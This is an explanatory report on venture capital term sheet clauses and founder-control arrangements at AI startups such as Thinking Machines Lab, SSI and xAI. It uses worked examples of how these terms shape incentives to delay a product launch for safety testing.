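# Venture-capital terms and the incentives of AI startups toward safety and public benefit

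## What a venture term sheet is and what its standard clauses reward

A venture capital term sheet is a short document in which an investor and a startup agree on the main terms of an investment: the share price, the order in which people are paid if the company is sold, and the decisions each side can vote on or block. Most of it is not legally binding, but lawyers use it to draft the binding contracts that govern the company until it fails, is sold or goes public. The investor is usually a venture capital fund, which buys minority stakes in young private companies and hopes to sell them years later at a large profit.

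AI companies now receive most of the venture capital invested in the United States. Cooley's *Q3 2026 Venture Financing Report* (2026), a survey by a law firm with a large startup practice, quotes a market-wide figure of 82.7% for AI's share of US venture deal value in the first three quarters of 2026. Some of these companies build systems whose failures could injure people who are neither shareholders nor parties to the investment contracts. This raises the question of whether different investment terms could lead AI startups to take more care over safety or share their gains more widely. This section starts with the standard terms because any alternative would replace or amend them.

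### How a venture fund makes its money

A venture fund is normally a partnership. Outside investors such as pension funds and university endowments promise it money, and a management firm picks the companies, takes seats on their boards and decides when to sell. The partnership has a fixed life, typically ten years with a possible extension of a year or two. The managers invest most of the money early and spend the remaining years turning shares back into cash. They usually earn a yearly fee of about 2% of the fund and about a fifth of its profits, so their income depends on profits across the whole fund within that period.

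Most venture investments disappoint, and a few very large successes produce most of a fund's gains, a pattern investors call power-law returns. A $200m fund might put $20m into each of ten startups and receive a fifth of each. If one later sells for $5bn, the fund collects $1bn, five times what it raised, and the other nine hardly matter. If instead each of the ten sells for $100m, which would please many founders, the fund only gets back its $200m, leaving its managers no profit to share. Managers will therefore want every company to try for a very large success, even when that makes a moderate one less likely.

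### From term sheet to charter and contracts

Most American startups and their investors begin from the same templates, which the National Venture Capital Association (NVCA), the trade body of US venture firms, publishes free on its website. Murray (2024), in *Predictability Is a Big Innovation When It Comes to VC Term Sheets*, reports a study by Robert Bartlett of Stanford, who examined nearly 5,000 funding agreements. In 2022, 85% of them followed the NVCA format, up from less than 3% in 2004. The forms date from 2003, when the general counsel of one venture firm brought together about two dozen lawyers to write them. Investors wanted to stop paying for custom drafting, and a cheap standard form makes any unusual clause look expensive. Bartlett worries that founders have few representatives among the lawyers who maintain the forms, although NVCA lists avoiding bias toward either side as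 one of the forms' purposes on its *Model Legal Documents* page.

A deal usually runs as follows. The two sides agree a term sheet, and NVCA's *Term Sheet for Series A Preferred Stock Financing* (2020) is the common model for a Series A, typically a startup's first large round from professional investors. Only its confidentiality clause and its "no-shop" clause, which stops the company from courting other investors for a set number of days, bind the company at once. Even so, the rest can have legal force. In a 2013 case that the form cites, the Delaware Supreme Court enforced a promise to negotiate in good faith on the lines of a term sheet that nobody had signed and whose every page carried the words "Non Binding Terms". The investor's lawyers then check the company's finances and legal affairs, and the parties turn the summary into five longer documents:

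- The certificate of incorporation, or charter, creates the new class of shares and defines its payout rights and vetoes.
- The stock purchase agreement covers the sale itself and the company's statements about its condition.
- The investors' rights agreement deals with information, later funding rounds and stock-market listings.
- The voting agreement fixes who sits on the board and when shareholders must support a sale.
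- The right of first refusal and co-sale agreement limits how founders and employees may sell their own shares.

The effect of a safety commitment in a financing depends on which document contains it, as well as on what it requires. The charter defines the shares, so it applies to every shareholder. According to Built In's *Founders' Cheatsheet*, an action that breaches the investor vetoes in a charter is void from the beginning. Ordinarily, only the people who signed one of the other contracts can enforce a promise in it.

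On 2 October 2025, the association announced that it had revised all five of these documents (NVCA, 2025). It did not revise the model term sheet, whose August 2020 text lists the options that the contracts set out in detail. Foley & Lardner's *Breaking Down the October 2, 2025 NVCA Updates* describes the main changes. The new purchase agreement has optional provisions for "tranched" rounds, in which the investor pays part of the money at the start and the rest when the company reaches a milestone, such as a revenue target or regulatory approval. An investor who fails to pay a later instalment may lose the special rights on the shares it already holds. Companies and investors now also state their position under two sets of US national-security rules, one on investment abroad in semiconductors, AI and quantum computing, the other on access to bulk personal data. The revised investors' rights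 agreement encourages companies to adopt policies on matters such as harassment and whistleblowing.

None of this concerns the safety of a company's products. But the revision shows that the standard form can cover matters other than money once a law or a strong professional expectation calls for them.

### Liquidation preference and conversion

Venture investors usually buy preferred stock, which carries payout and veto rights that the common stock held by founders and employees lacks. The most important is the liquidation preference, the right to receive a fixed sum, usually the amount invested, before common stockholders receive anything when the company is sold or shut down. Without it, founders who sold a fifth of their company for $20m could shut it down the next day and keep $16m of the investor's money.

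In NVCA's model, a merger in which the existing shareholders lose their majority counts as a liquidation, as does a sale or exclusive licence of substantially all the company's assets. Founders therefore cannot avoid the liquidation preference by selling the technology and keeping the corporate shell.

NVCA's term sheet offers three versions of the preference. In each, the fixed sum is a multiple of the price the investor paid, so "1x" means the investor's money back. A holder of *non-participating* preferred stock receives the fixed sum or the amount its shares would earn as common stock, whichever is greater. A holder of *participating* preferred stock receives the fixed sum and also shares in what remains. The third version is participating stock with a cap, which lets the holder receive both until the total reaches an agreed multiple of the investment.

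An investor can choose to convert each preferred share into common stock, at first one for one. Preferred stock also converts automatically when the company goes public in an offering of at least a set size, or when a set proportion of the preferred holders agree to it. Automatic conversion ends the preference and vetoes attached to the preferred stock, including any safety veto an investor had negotiated as a right of those shares.

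Suppose an investor pays $20m for 20% of a company, which values the whole company at $100m on paper. The company has no debt and no other preferred stock. The numbers in this example are illustrative.

| Sale price | Investor, 1x non-participating | Common stock | Investor, 1x participating | Common stock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $50m | $20m | $30m | $26m | $24m |
| $100m | $20m | $80m | $36m | $64m |
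| $1bn | $200m | $800m | $216m | $784m |

An investor with a non-participating preference can take either its $20m preference or, by converting to common stock, a fifth of the sale price. In a $50m sale it keeps the preference, because a fifth would be only $10m. At $100m the two options pay the same, and at $1bn it converts and collects $200m. An investor with a participating preference takes $20m first and then a fifth of the rest. Participation adds proportionally more in a modest sale, raising the investor's take by 80% at $100m, compared with 8% at $1bn.

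A ceiling on participation is a weak limit on profit because the investor can avoid it by converting to common stock. If an investor pays $20m for a fifth of a company and holds participating stock with a ceiling of three times its money, its payout climbs to $60m when the sale price reaches $220m and stays there until the price reaches $300m. Above that price, the investor does better by converting and taking a fifth of everything. A true return cap, meaning a limit on what an investor may ever receive, must also apply after conversion.

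Most venture deals use the plain version. Of the 162 financings that Cooley handled in the third quarter of 2026, 97.5% had a 1x preference and 98.1% used non-participating stock. Cooley's *Record $85.7 Billion Invested; Up Rounds Remain Strong* (2026) gives 95.8% and 96.4% for the previous quarter. *The Entrepreneurs Report* (2026), from Wilson Sonsini, another large startup law firm, found non-participating stock in 97% of deals in the first half of 2026, up from 90% in 2021. Terms are a little harsher in later rounds. WilmerHale (2026) found participating stock in 4% of first rounds in 2025 and 11% of later ones, and preferences above 1x in none of the first rounds and 5% of the later ones.

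The firms' figures agree closely, although each firm counts only deals it worked on, so the samples are not random. Fenwick's *Venture Beacon Q1 2026* (2026), which uses broader customer data from Carta, a keeper of share registers for startups, reports similar results. Terms become harsher when companies are weak. Among Wilson Sonsini's 2022 "down rounds", in which companies sold shares for less than in the previous round, 36% had participating stock. In the first half of 2026, the firm saw too few down rounds to report a figure.

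The usual deal of 2026 therefore gives the investor a minimum payout and unlimited upside, with a range of sale prices in between where its payout stays the same. In the example, the investor receives $20m whether the company sells for $20m or $100m, while the founders and employees go from nothing to $80m. Within that range, the investor has no direct financial reason to prefer a higher price. Above $100m, it gains 20 cents on every further dollar.

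### Anti-dilution

The preference guards against a bad sale. Anti-dilution clauses deal with a bad funding round, in which the company later sells new shares for less than the earlier investor paid. They lower the "conversion price", so that each old preferred share turns into more than one share of common stock. NVCA's model uses this formula:

CP2 = CP1 × (A + B) / (A + C)

CP1 and CP2 are the conversion prices before and after the new round. A is the number of shares outstanding before the round, B is the number the new money would have bought at the old price, and C is the number the company actually issues.

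Suppose that the example company has 10 million shares, of which the investor bought 2 million at $10. It then runs short of cash and raises $10m by selling 2 million new shares at $5 each. A is 10 million, B is 1 million and C is 2 million, so the conversion price falls from $10 to about $9.17. The investor's stake now converts into 2.18 million shares, or 17.9% of the company, compared with 16.7% without the clause. This method is called "weighted average" because the adjustment depends on the size of the lower-priced round. Under the harsher "full ratchet", the conversion price would drop to $5 and the investor would end up with 28.6%. About four-fifths of the difference would come from the founders' and employees' stakes.

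Full ratchets have almost vanished. Wilson Sonsini found them in 1% of deals in the first half of 2026, and the broad weighted-average formula in 98%. This matters slightly for safety, because a startup that holds back a product for testing may run low on money and have to sell shares at a low price. In this example, the anti-dilution adjustment under the standard formula would reduce the founders' ownership by only about one percentage point. The low price itself has a much larger effect, reducing the founders' and employees' stake from 80% to about 67% before any adjustment.

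Under a related clause, pay-to-play, investors who refuse to buy their portion of a later round may have their preferred stock converted to common. Cooley found the clause in 11.1% of deals in the third quarter of 2026, the highest share since the firm began its survey in 2014. It may be the more useful clause for a company that needs bridge funding through a long period of testing, because it gives existing investors a reason to keep funding it.

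### Board seats and vetoes

Investors also want a say in how the company spends their money. *Aligned Structuring of AI Startups*, Weiss's law review article on the governance of OpenAI and Anthropic, gives the usual explanation that founders know much more than investors about the technology and their own abilities as managers. A board seat gives the investor information, and a veto protects against founders who serve themselves or make mistakes.

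In the sample arrangement in NVCA's *Voting Agreement* (2025), the preferred holders elect one director, the common holders elect two, and all shareholders together elect the rest. One of the common seats can belong to the chief executive, who loses it on leaving the job. Another optional seat goes to an outsider the other directors agree on. The drafters say the possible arrangements are "almost limitless". In the 2025 financings that the Canadian law firm Osler studied, boards averaged 4.9 directors, and 58.9% of the deals reserved a seat for the chief executive.

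Founders tend to lose control of the board over time because, as Weiss describes it, each investor who leads a large round usually gets a seat. Founders start with full control, come to share it equally and may end up in the minority. New shares also dilute their votes as shareholders. Weiss adds that whoever supplies the money or computing power a startup cannot do without has influence over it, regardless of the votes its charter grants.

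Vetoes give investors power even while they hold few seats. A protective provision forbids the company to take a listed action without the consent of a named class of holders, here the preferred stock. NVCA's list includes:

- selling or dissolving the company;
- changing the charter in a way that harms the preferred stock;
- issuing shares that rank equally with or above the existing preferred;
- buying back shares or paying dividends;
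- borrowing above a set amount;
- changing the number of directors.

Actions on a second, optional list require the approval of a director elected by the preferred holders. The list covers hiring and firing senior executives, licensing important technology outside the ordinary course of business, large strategic partnerships, and entering or leaving a line of business. According to Built In, the lists tend to grow as a company raises more money. Wilson Sonsini's table of deal terms omits protective provisions, presumably because few preferred rounds lack them. The closest available indication of how common they are is that 85% of agreements follow the NVCA form, which contains the list.

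These lists do not include releasing a new AI model, skipping a test, or cutting a safety team's budget. An investor who disliked a launch would have to argue against it on the board like any other director. Withdrawing from a dangerous product line, however, could well count as leaving a line of business and so need the investor director's consent. The standard vetoes protect the investors' money from changes in the deal, whether those changes would make the company more careful or less.

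Investors' veto rights also make it harder to change a company's structure later. Suppose a startup wants to create a mission steward, a person or body with control rights but no financial stake, charged with protecting the company's public purpose. That will probably require a new class of shares, an amended charter or more directors, and the existing investors can usually block at least one of these. A founder who waits until the third funding round to propose it needs consent from the holders of a percentage of the preferred stock set by the charter, and by then investors from two earlier rounds hold that stock.

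### Drag-along and exit rights

A fund with a ten-year life must eventually sell. Several clauses make sure that it can.

A drag-along clause obliges shareholders to vote for a sale that certain others have approved. It protects the buyer and the majority from small holders who refuse to sign or who demand a court valuation of their shares. NVCA describes such clauses as customary though not universal, and says they are generally not meant to let investors force a sale on their own. Whether investors can do so depends on which approvals the contract requires. The model agreement offers three, which the parties can combine: a vote of the preferred holders, a vote of the common stock held by founders and other large holders who still work at the company, and approval by the board. Founders can block a sale to a buyer they regard as reckless if the contract requires all three, but they may have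 to vote for the sale if it requires only the preferred holders' approval.

Registration rights let investors require the company to register their shares with the US securities regulator so that they can sell them to the public. Under the model term sheet, holders of an agreed percentage may first request this three to five years after the investment or six months after a listing, whichever comes earlier. They may also add their shares to an offering the company is already making. In return, they promise not to sell for up to 180 days after the listing if the underwriters ask. Co-sale rights apply to private sales and let investors sell a proportionate number of shares alongside a founder or large employee shareholder who has found a buyer.

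Redemption is the remaining way for investors to exit. Under the standard clause, they can require the company, from the fifth year onward, to buy back their shares at the original price in three annual instalments. The clause is meant for a company that survives but never attracts a buyer. NVCA's drafters call such clauses "rare and even more rarely exercised", and explain that the law may forbid a company to pay out money just when investors would most want it back. Redemption rights are rare in recent counts too, though their frequency varies. Cooley's first report on the second quarter of 2026 found them in 5.4% of deals, but the firm found them in only 0.6% in the third quarter. Wilson Sonsini reported 5% for the first half of the year. In samples of this size, a handful of deals can move the figure by several percentage points.

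In practice, nearly every venture investor depends on a sale or a listing. A company that stays independent, earns a steady profit and never lists its shares may do a lot of good and still leave the fund with nothing to distribute when the fund's ten-year term ends.

### A launch decision in the same company

The investor in the earlier example has $20m in the company and a 1x non-participating preference. The company has a new AI product ready, and its board must decide whether to launch now or delay for several months of safety tests. Launching now gives a 10% chance that a buyer pays $5bn for the company, and otherwise the shares are worth nothing. Delaying lowers the chance of the $5bn sale to 8%, since a competitor may launch first, but adds a 40% chance of a sale at $100m. If neither sale happens, the shares are worth nothing.

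A sale at $5bn pays the investor $1bn, and a sale at $100m pays it $20m. The expected payouts are therefore:

- launch now: 10% × $1bn = $100m;
- delay for tests: 8% × $1bn + 40% × $20m = $80m + $8m = $88m.

Delay raises the chance of any payout from 10% to 48%, but it lowers the investor's expected payout by $12m. It also makes the earlier fund, with ten such companies, more likely to end without a profit. That fund needs at least one $5bn sale to make a profit, since even ten sales at $100m would only return its $200m. If the companies' fortunes are independent of each other, the chance that none reaches $5bn is 35% if all ten launch immediately and 43% if all ten delay.

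The founders and employees also do better on average by launching, since the common stock as a whole is then worth an average of $400m, compared with $352m if the company runs the tests. But unlike the fund, which has ten companies, they have only one. Many people would prefer a 48% chance of some money to a 10% chance of a vast amount, and a founder who felt that way would want the tests out of self-interest alone. Other founders care mostly about being first, and these figures can't show which kind of founder a company has.

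The preference clause contributes less to this result than one might expect. At a price of $100m, the preference and a fifth of the proceeds are both worth $20m, so an investor with ordinary common shares would also prefer to launch. Harsher clauses do change the comparison. Participating stock narrows the gap to about $102m for launching against $96m for delay. With a 3x non-participating preference, the investor would take $60m from the $100m sale, and delay would win by $104m to $100m. These terms, which founders usually dread, make an investor behave more like a lender, who wants the company to survive and gains comparatively little from a spectacular success. But the founders' own expected loss from delaying would grow from $48m to $64m, so the clause would shift the pressure to launch from the investor to the founders. A cap on the investor's return could also reverse its ranking, by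 shrinking its payout from the $1bn outcome.

Neither the $100m nor the $88m includes harm to outsiders. Suppose launching without the tests adds a 1% chance of $10bn of damage to outsiders, an expected loss of $100m. The shareholders together gain $60m on average from launching early, so the expected harm exceeds their gain. The investor's figures would change only if lawsuits, regulators or a nervous buyer lowered the sale price to reflect some of the damage. Even then, shareholders generally cannot lose more than they invested, and the victims bear any damage beyond what the company and its insurers can pay.

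### What directors owe, and to whom

Company law might require the board to consider outsiders even if the payout rights don't account for them. Some AI companies have tried to create such a requirement by becoming public benefit corporations (PBCs), which are for-profit companies whose directors have an additional duty. Under Delaware law, the directors must balance the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and a public benefit named in the charter. In the launch example, a PBC's directors would have to include the possible victims' interests in this balance, but they would not have to give those interests any particular weight.

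Outsiders can do very little to enforce the duty. Delaware's statute allows only shareholders who hold, alone or together, at least 2% of the shares (or, in a listed company, the lesser of 2% and $2m worth) to sue over the balancing duty. Directors owe no duty to anyone merely because that person has an interest in the public benefit. A balancing decision stands if the directors were informed and disinterested, unless no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve of it. The company must report to its shareholders at least every two years on how it has pursued the benefit, but it need not make the report public unless its charter or bylaws require it. So the investor with 20% could sue over the decision to launch, but someone injured by the product could not sue on this ground, though they might have other legal claims.

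The ordinary corporation is also more permissive than many people believe. Startups are overwhelmingly Delaware companies. Murray reports that by 2022 every charter in Bartlett's sample came from Delaware, and NVCA's *Certificate of Incorporation* is drafted for Delaware companies. Weiss argues that people largely overstate both the directors' duty to maximise profit and the risk of a lawsuit if they put safety first. Even on a strict view of the duty to shareholders, directors may favour safety if they can plausibly connect it to the company's long-term value, and courts rarely second-guess them. Startups can also ask shareholders to promise in advance not to sue. In any case, Silicon Valley investors seldom take founders to court, because a reputation for doing so would lose them future deals.

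In the example, the board of an ordinary corporation could safely choose the delay despite the lower expected payout. It would cite the value of customers' trust or the cost of a scandal, and nobody could prove it wrong. But it could not comfortably admit that the delay would make shareholders poorer even in the long run and choose it anyway for the sake of strangers. A PBC board could do so openly. This difference is real but narrow, and it concerns what directors are allowed to do. Shareholders elect the directors in both kinds of company, unless the charter gives some of the seats to somebody else, and a board that often used its freedom against the investors' wishes might soon be replaced.

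### What an alternative term can change

Changing a startup's legal form therefore has almost no effect on its financial incentives, but changing the investment terms can affect them. Such changes can target four things.

Terms can change the payout order. As the 3x preference example showed, placing an investor earlier in that order can make it more cautious and the founders less so. Terms can also change the size of the return. A return cap limits it, usually to a multiple of the sum invested, and the contract must separately specify who receives the money above the cap.

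Votes and vetoes can change without changing the payouts. A mission steward might elect some of the directors or hold a veto like the ones preferred holders have now. An investor might also ask for a safety covenant, a contractual promise that the company will take, or refrain from, a specified action related to safety. NVCA's term sheet already separates money from control in an optional clause for foreign investors whose purchase awaits a US national-security review. Until the government clears the deal, such an investor may pay for its shares and vote them, but it may not have a board seat, see confidential technical information or take part in decisions about critical technologies. The drafters wrote that clause because a public authority could otherwise stop the investment or unwind it. No such authority backs a mission steward, so the company and its investors have to agree to one voluntarily.

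Finally, redeemable equity changes how investors exit. It consists of shares that the company may or must buy back at an agreed price, so that investors get their money without a sale of the company or a public listing. A standard redemption right is a fallback for when a company has failed to find a buyer, whereas redeemable equity makes the buyback the plan from the start. The company then has to earn enough cash to pay for it, which is hard for a business that spends everything it raises on computing power.

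## Founder control in the most sought-after AI financings

Investors accept unusual terms when they are afraid of missing a deal. *When Everyone Wants In*, a May 2026 article by the law firm Goodwin, describes how founders of the most popular AI startups have used that fear. Private capital funds worldwide held $4.63 trillion of uninvested money in mid-2025, and many of those funds were chasing stakes in the same few companies. The clauses that founders obtained aren't new, but founders now ask for several together, often in a company's first round from professional investors.

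### What the founders asked for

Most of the terms concern control. Some founders get a majority of the board seats, or a seat whose vote outweighs the others. Unlike the standard form's seat for the chief executive, these rights don't depend on holding that job, so a founder who has stepped down from management can still control the board.

Founders' common stock typically carries ten votes a share. If every other share has one vote, the founders keep a majority of the shareholder votes until their stake falls to one-eleventh of the company, about 9%.

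Founders may also get vetoes over a sale, new funding rounds, major changes of direction, and the hiring and firing of executives. These are usually narrower than the vetoes investors receive, but common stock has no comparable rights in an ordinary deal. Because founders exercise these vetoes as shareholders, they are mostly free to use them for selfish or charitable reasons, whereas a director must act in the company's interest. Delaware courts do, however, hold controlling shareholders to some duties.

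Meanwhile, investors' veto rights narrow. A contract might let them block a sale only if it would return less than three times their money. For the investor in the earlier example, who paid $20m for a fifth of the company, that threshold is a sale price of $300m. Above it, the founders could accept a moderate offer that a fund seeking a $5bn success would rather refuse, or sell to a careless buyer, without the investor's consent.

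The other terms concern money. Contracts may set dates on which founders can sell some of their shares, often timed to reduce their taxes, and the company and investors may waive in advance their right to buy those shares first. An early sale could affect the launch decision described earlier. A founder who has already made $10m from selling shares has less need of the safer $100m outcome and may be more willing to gamble on the $5bn one. But that founder can also more easily afford a costly delay. Some first financings also combine two rounds and fix a higher price for the second in advance, so the company doesn't have to negotiate again between them.

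Goodwin lists no terms about product safety or sharing gains with the public. In its account, founders used their bargaining power to keep control and take some money out early.

Goodwin also stresses that these terms appear in only a narrow part of the market, and that investor-friendly vetoes remain normal elsewhere. It expects that terms from famous deals may spread, because founders' lawyers cite them as precedents. Research startups known as "neolabs" are a visible part of this narrow market. Singh's *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?* cites a count by The Economist of 29 neolabs, founded over two years, which raised $23bn between them. Fewer than 35% had released a commercial product.

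### Thinking Machines Lab

Mira Murati, formerly OpenAI's chief technology officer, and other OpenAI veterans founded Thinking Machines Lab as a public benefit corporation in February 2025, according to The Daily Upside's *Nvidia Partnership Hints at Big Ambitions for Former OpenAI Tech Chief's Startup*. That spring, The Information reported that documents the company had shared with potential investors gave Murati a board vote equal to all the other directors' votes combined, plus one.

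On a board with four other directors, Murati's vote would count as five out of nine. If investors added six directors, it would count as 11 out of 21. She would keep a majority however many seats were added. According to The Information, the vote would cover decisions such as accepting an acquisition offer, firing executives and setting their pay.

Garfinkle (2025), drawing on the same reporting, writes in *The new extreme in 'founder friendly' deals* that the founding team was also to hold shares with 100 times the usual votes. Holders of such shares would keep a majority of shareholder votes with as little as 1% of the company. Thinking Machines declined to comment on the terms. The reports do not specify which vetoes the preferred stock kept, and a dominant board vote would not by itself remove them.

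In July 2025, the company confirmed that it had raised $2bn at a valuation of $12bn, which Fortune (2025) called the largest seed round ever. Two venture capitalists offered reasons why investors agreed to the terms. Greg Sands of Costanoa Ventures told Garfinkle that the special vote solves a real problem for founders, since investors gain more board seats from round to round. Don Butler of Thomvest Ventures pointed to the liquidation preference. If the company disappointed, a buyer such as Microsoft would probably pay one or two billion dollars just to hire the team, so investors could expect their money back. They would still profit if the company became the next Google. On this view, the preference made it less risky for investors to give up control.

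Thinking Machines lost two co-founders despite founder control of its board. Andrew Tulloch left for Meta in October 2025. Axios' *Venture capital faces new challenge from AI founders* suggested that investors might respond with "key-man" clauses, which would let them out of a deal if named people left, or with slower vesting, so that founders earn their shares over a longer period. Many founders now receive 25% of their shares at the start and 40% within a year. In January 2026, the company fired Barret Zoph, another co-founder. The Decoder's *Thinking Machines could face tough questions from investors after talent exodus* reported that it lost five employees within a week, including Zoph, and that four of them joined OpenAI.

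Thinking Machines still attracted investors. Nvidia, whose chips most AI companies train on, bought a stake in the startup in March 2026, and Thinking Machines agreed in the same deal to deploy at least one gigawatt of Nvidia's hardware. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, has said that a gigawatt of data-centre capacity costs $50bn to $60bn. By September the startup was in talks to raise a further $5bn to $6bn at a valuation of at least $40bn, with Nvidia supplying about half, according to *Nvidia would fund half of Thinking Machines Lab's raise* (Dina, 2026). Nvidia is a corporate investor, an operating company that invests for strategic reasons as well as financial return. Murati may be able to outvote the rest of the board, but she would still have good reason not to anger a company that supplies both chips and capital.

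### Safe Superintelligence

Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, co-founded Safe Superintelligence (SSI) in June 2024 to build one product, a safe AI system more capable than people. SSI says in its public statement that its business model leaves safety and progress "insulated from short-term commercial pressures". The statement contains nothing about votes, return caps or investors' rights. Hetzner (2024) noted at the launch that the founders had not said whether investors' profits would be capped.

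SSI's insulation seems to come from having plenty of cash and no product to sell. This protects it from customers and quarterly targets, but not necessarily from its shareholders, who include ordinary venture firms such as Andreessen Horowitz and Sequoia. In a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Sutskever praised the idea of staying out of the market's "rat race" until the research was ready. When Patel asked whether SSI still planned to go straight to superintelligence, Sutskever said "Maybe". He thought the work might take too long, and had come to see value in showing the public powerful AI as it develops. He said only that the answer to how SSI would make money would reveal itself.

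Meta tried to buy SSI, was refused, and then hired its chief executive, Daniel Gross, in July 2025, according to the website i-SCOOP. SSI hasn't disclosed who had the votes to refuse. In July 2026, Nvidia (2026) announced an investment in SSI without publishing the terms, and said the partnership would increase the startup's computing power about tenfold. Singh, again citing The Economist, puts the investment at $5bn, which would be more than SSI had raised from everyone else. A month after Nvidia's announcement, Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) reported that investors were believed to be pressing the company for progress toward a product.

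### xAI's benefit-corporation status

SSI's promise is informal, so its leaders can drop it at any time. Elon Musk's xAI began with a legal commitment, incorporating in Nevada in 2023 as a benefit corporation, that state's version of the PBC. Its purpose was to create "a material positive impact on society and the environment". The Decoder reported that Nevada law required a yearly outside assessment and a published report on the company's impact.

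xAI was a Nevada public benefit corporation until May 2024, according to state records described in MediaPost's *xAI Quietly Rescinds 'Public Benefit Corp' In Nevada*. The group Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology found the filings, and CNBC reported on them in 2025. According to a Dailymotion summary of CNBC's story, xAI had never published an impact report, and Musk's lawyer was still calling it a benefit corporation in court papers in May 2025.

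Musk could not necessarily end the status alone. The Nevada statute, as printed in Justia's *2019 Nevada Revised Statutes* (2019), requires the company to delete the benefit statement from its articles by a "minimum status vote". The definition published by the Nevada Legislature (2025) requires two-thirds of the votes in every class or series of shares, including shares that normally cannot vote. Anyone with more than a third of the votes in one class could therefore have blocked the change, so extra votes on a founder's shares would not have been enough if investors held a separate class.

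If xAI followed the statute, every class of its shareholders agreed to drop the commitment. The rule protects investors from a founder who wants to change the company's purpose, but only shareholders had a vote.

### Hiring the staff and licensing the technology

Butler's expectation that a large company would simply hire Murati's team had precedents. In 2024, three AI startups made deals in which a technology giant took on their leaders and licensed their models without buying the company:

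- In March, Microsoft hired two of Inflection's co-founders and most of its staff. Press reports put its payments at about $650m, mostly for a licence.
- In June, Amazon hired Adept's chief executive and much of its team and licensed its technology. Adept's investors reportedly got back roughly what they had put in.
- In August, Google hired the founders of Character.AI and some of its researchers. It reportedly paid about $2.7bn, which bought out the investors at around two and a half times the company's previous valuation.

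The startup may repay investors by distributing the licence fee to shareholders, or the buyer's money may go toward buying their shares. Neither route requires a sale of the company. The licences in these deals were non-exclusive, so they would not count as a liquidation under NVCA's model charter, and employees are not assets that a company can sell.

Suppose a buyer thinks the team and technology of the example company are worth $300m. In an ordinary sale, the investor would convert its shares and receive $60m, leaving $240m for the common stock. Instead, the buyer pays the company $60m for a non-exclusive licence and offers $240m in pay to the people it wants to hire. If the company then closes and distributes the fee in the usual order, the investor takes its $20m preference and the common stockholders share $40m. The investor gets its money back but receives $40m less than in a sale.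 Employees the buyer doesn't hire do much worse, because most of the money goes to the colleagues it does hire.

The investor can usually still veto dividends and share buybacks and, in some deals, unusual licences of important technology, which gives it some bargaining power. But it can't make the founders stay, and a founder who controls the board may have negotiated some of those vetoes away.

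Safety terms could fail in the same way. A mission steward's veto over a sale would not apply, because there would be no sale. A safety covenant binds the startup, not the people who leave it or their new employer, and a cap on returns from shares doesn't limit a salary. Inflection was itself a PBC, but its directors' balancing duty did not carry over to Microsoft when its staff moved there. Lawyers could widen the definition of a sale to cover a licence combined with the departure of key staff. That would protect the payout, but the safety promises still wouldn't bind the new employer.

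### Who can stop a founder

A founder with Murati's reported vote could order the safety tests in the launch example even if investor directors objected to losing $12m of expected payout, and those directors could not dismiss the founder for it. One reason to trust founders with such a decision is that they usually know the product better than outsiders do, so they may be less likely to miss a danger. Weiss distinguishes unsafe choices that come from failing to recognise a danger from those that come from a conflict of interest.

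The same vote would let a founder skip the tests over everyone else's objections. Nnamdi Okike of 645 Ventures told Garfinkle that such an arrangement defeats the core function of a board, because the other directors no longer have a real say in major decisions. The effect on safety depends on what those directors would have done. In the launch example, the investor also wants to launch early and has no veto over releases, so founder control makes little difference to safety. It does more harm if the founder is overconfident or desperate to be first and an independent director, or an investor worried about a scandal, would have insisted on testing.

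Unrestricted control therefore makes safety depend heavily on one person's judgement, possibly for a long time. Goodwin notes that the founders of Google and Facebook still have the control they secured before those companies went public. A narrower term, which Goodwin doesn't list, would let the founder block a launch but not force one through against the other directors. This could protect a cautious founder without letting a reckless one override the board.

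## Values pages, investor pledges and safety covenants

As a milder alternative to founder control, founders and investors can write down what they expect of each other without changing voting rights or payouts. Obvious Ventures, a venture firm that looks for companies with a social or environmental purpose, proposed this in January 2017.

### A page of values

The World Positive Term Sheet is an ordinary term sheet with a page or two added. Joaquin (2017) explained in *Introducing the World Positive Term Sheet* that term sheets cover economics and control but omit values, and that founders often clash with their boards over values long after taking the money.

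The page has headings for the company's mission, diversity, sustainability and charitable giving, and Joaquin advised founders to use only the ones that fit. His sample is for a fictional battery company, Distributed Energy. Its founders intend to recruit a woman for the vacant independent board seat, pay for audits of their suppliers and pledge 1% of their own stock to charity. A few promises are specific enough to check. For example, staff would get five paid days a year for volunteering, and part of the team bonus would depend on completing three of them. Both the founders and the investors sign the page.

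Joaquin wrote that the terms are "about alignment not enforcement". The values page is not meant to alter the binding contracts unless the company is a Delaware public benefit corporation, which can put the page's mission into its charter as its public benefit. Even then, promises that appear in neither the charter nor the contracts are not binding.

An AI company could use a values page to record that it will finish its safety tests before a launch, even if a competitor launches first. The founder could remind an investor director of the page, but the director could still vote to launch before the tests were finished.

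There is little evidence of use. Iman Abuzeid, who runs the healthcare hiring company Incredible Health, said in 2018 that she had expected writing down the company's values to be trivial but found it one of the most meaningful things the founders had done. Joaquin (2022), in *The ESG Term Sheet*, called the response to the idea overwhelmingly positive but gave no count of companies. By then Obvious was adding a shorter text to every term sheet it issued, committing the company to work with the firm on environmental, social and governance (ESG) goals "appropriate for the Company". The firm had decided that formal ESG measurement doesn't suit very young startups, because most of the questions don't apply to a business with fewer than ten employees. It was also discussing with NVCA whether to add a similar paragraph to the association's model term sheet.

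Writing a mission into the charter goes further than a signed page, and it doesn't seem to deter investors. *Breaking with Shareholder Primacy* (Chen and Mezzanotti, 2026) compared Delaware PBCs with other Delaware startups and found that 11.2% of the PBCs raised venture capital within three years of founding, against 5.6% of startups generally. Among companies that both converted to PBC status and raised venture money, nearly 80% converted after the first investment, when their investors could usually have blocked the change. Chen and Mezzanotti attribute these patterns more to investors' preferences than to any advantage of the legal form. For instance, investment in local PBCs fell in states that barred public pension funds from considering social aims. A stated mission therefore seems to help like-minded founders and investors find each other, which is roughly what Obvious wanted from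 its page. Chen and Mezzanotti note, however, that PBC status doesn't guarantee they will run the company differently.

### The 2023 responsible-AI commitments

In 2023 a group of investors tried to set expectations for the whole market. Responsible Innovation Labs, a nonprofit co-founded by Hemant Taneja of the venture firm General Catalyst, published voluntary AI commitments for startups and their backers on 14 November. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo joined the launch. According to InvestmentNews' *Top VC firms pledge responsible strategy on AI startups* (2023), the first 35 firms to sign included General Catalyst, Bain Capital, Insight Partners and Lux Capital. Some startups also signed, including Inflection. Microsoft hired most of Inflection's staff four months later.

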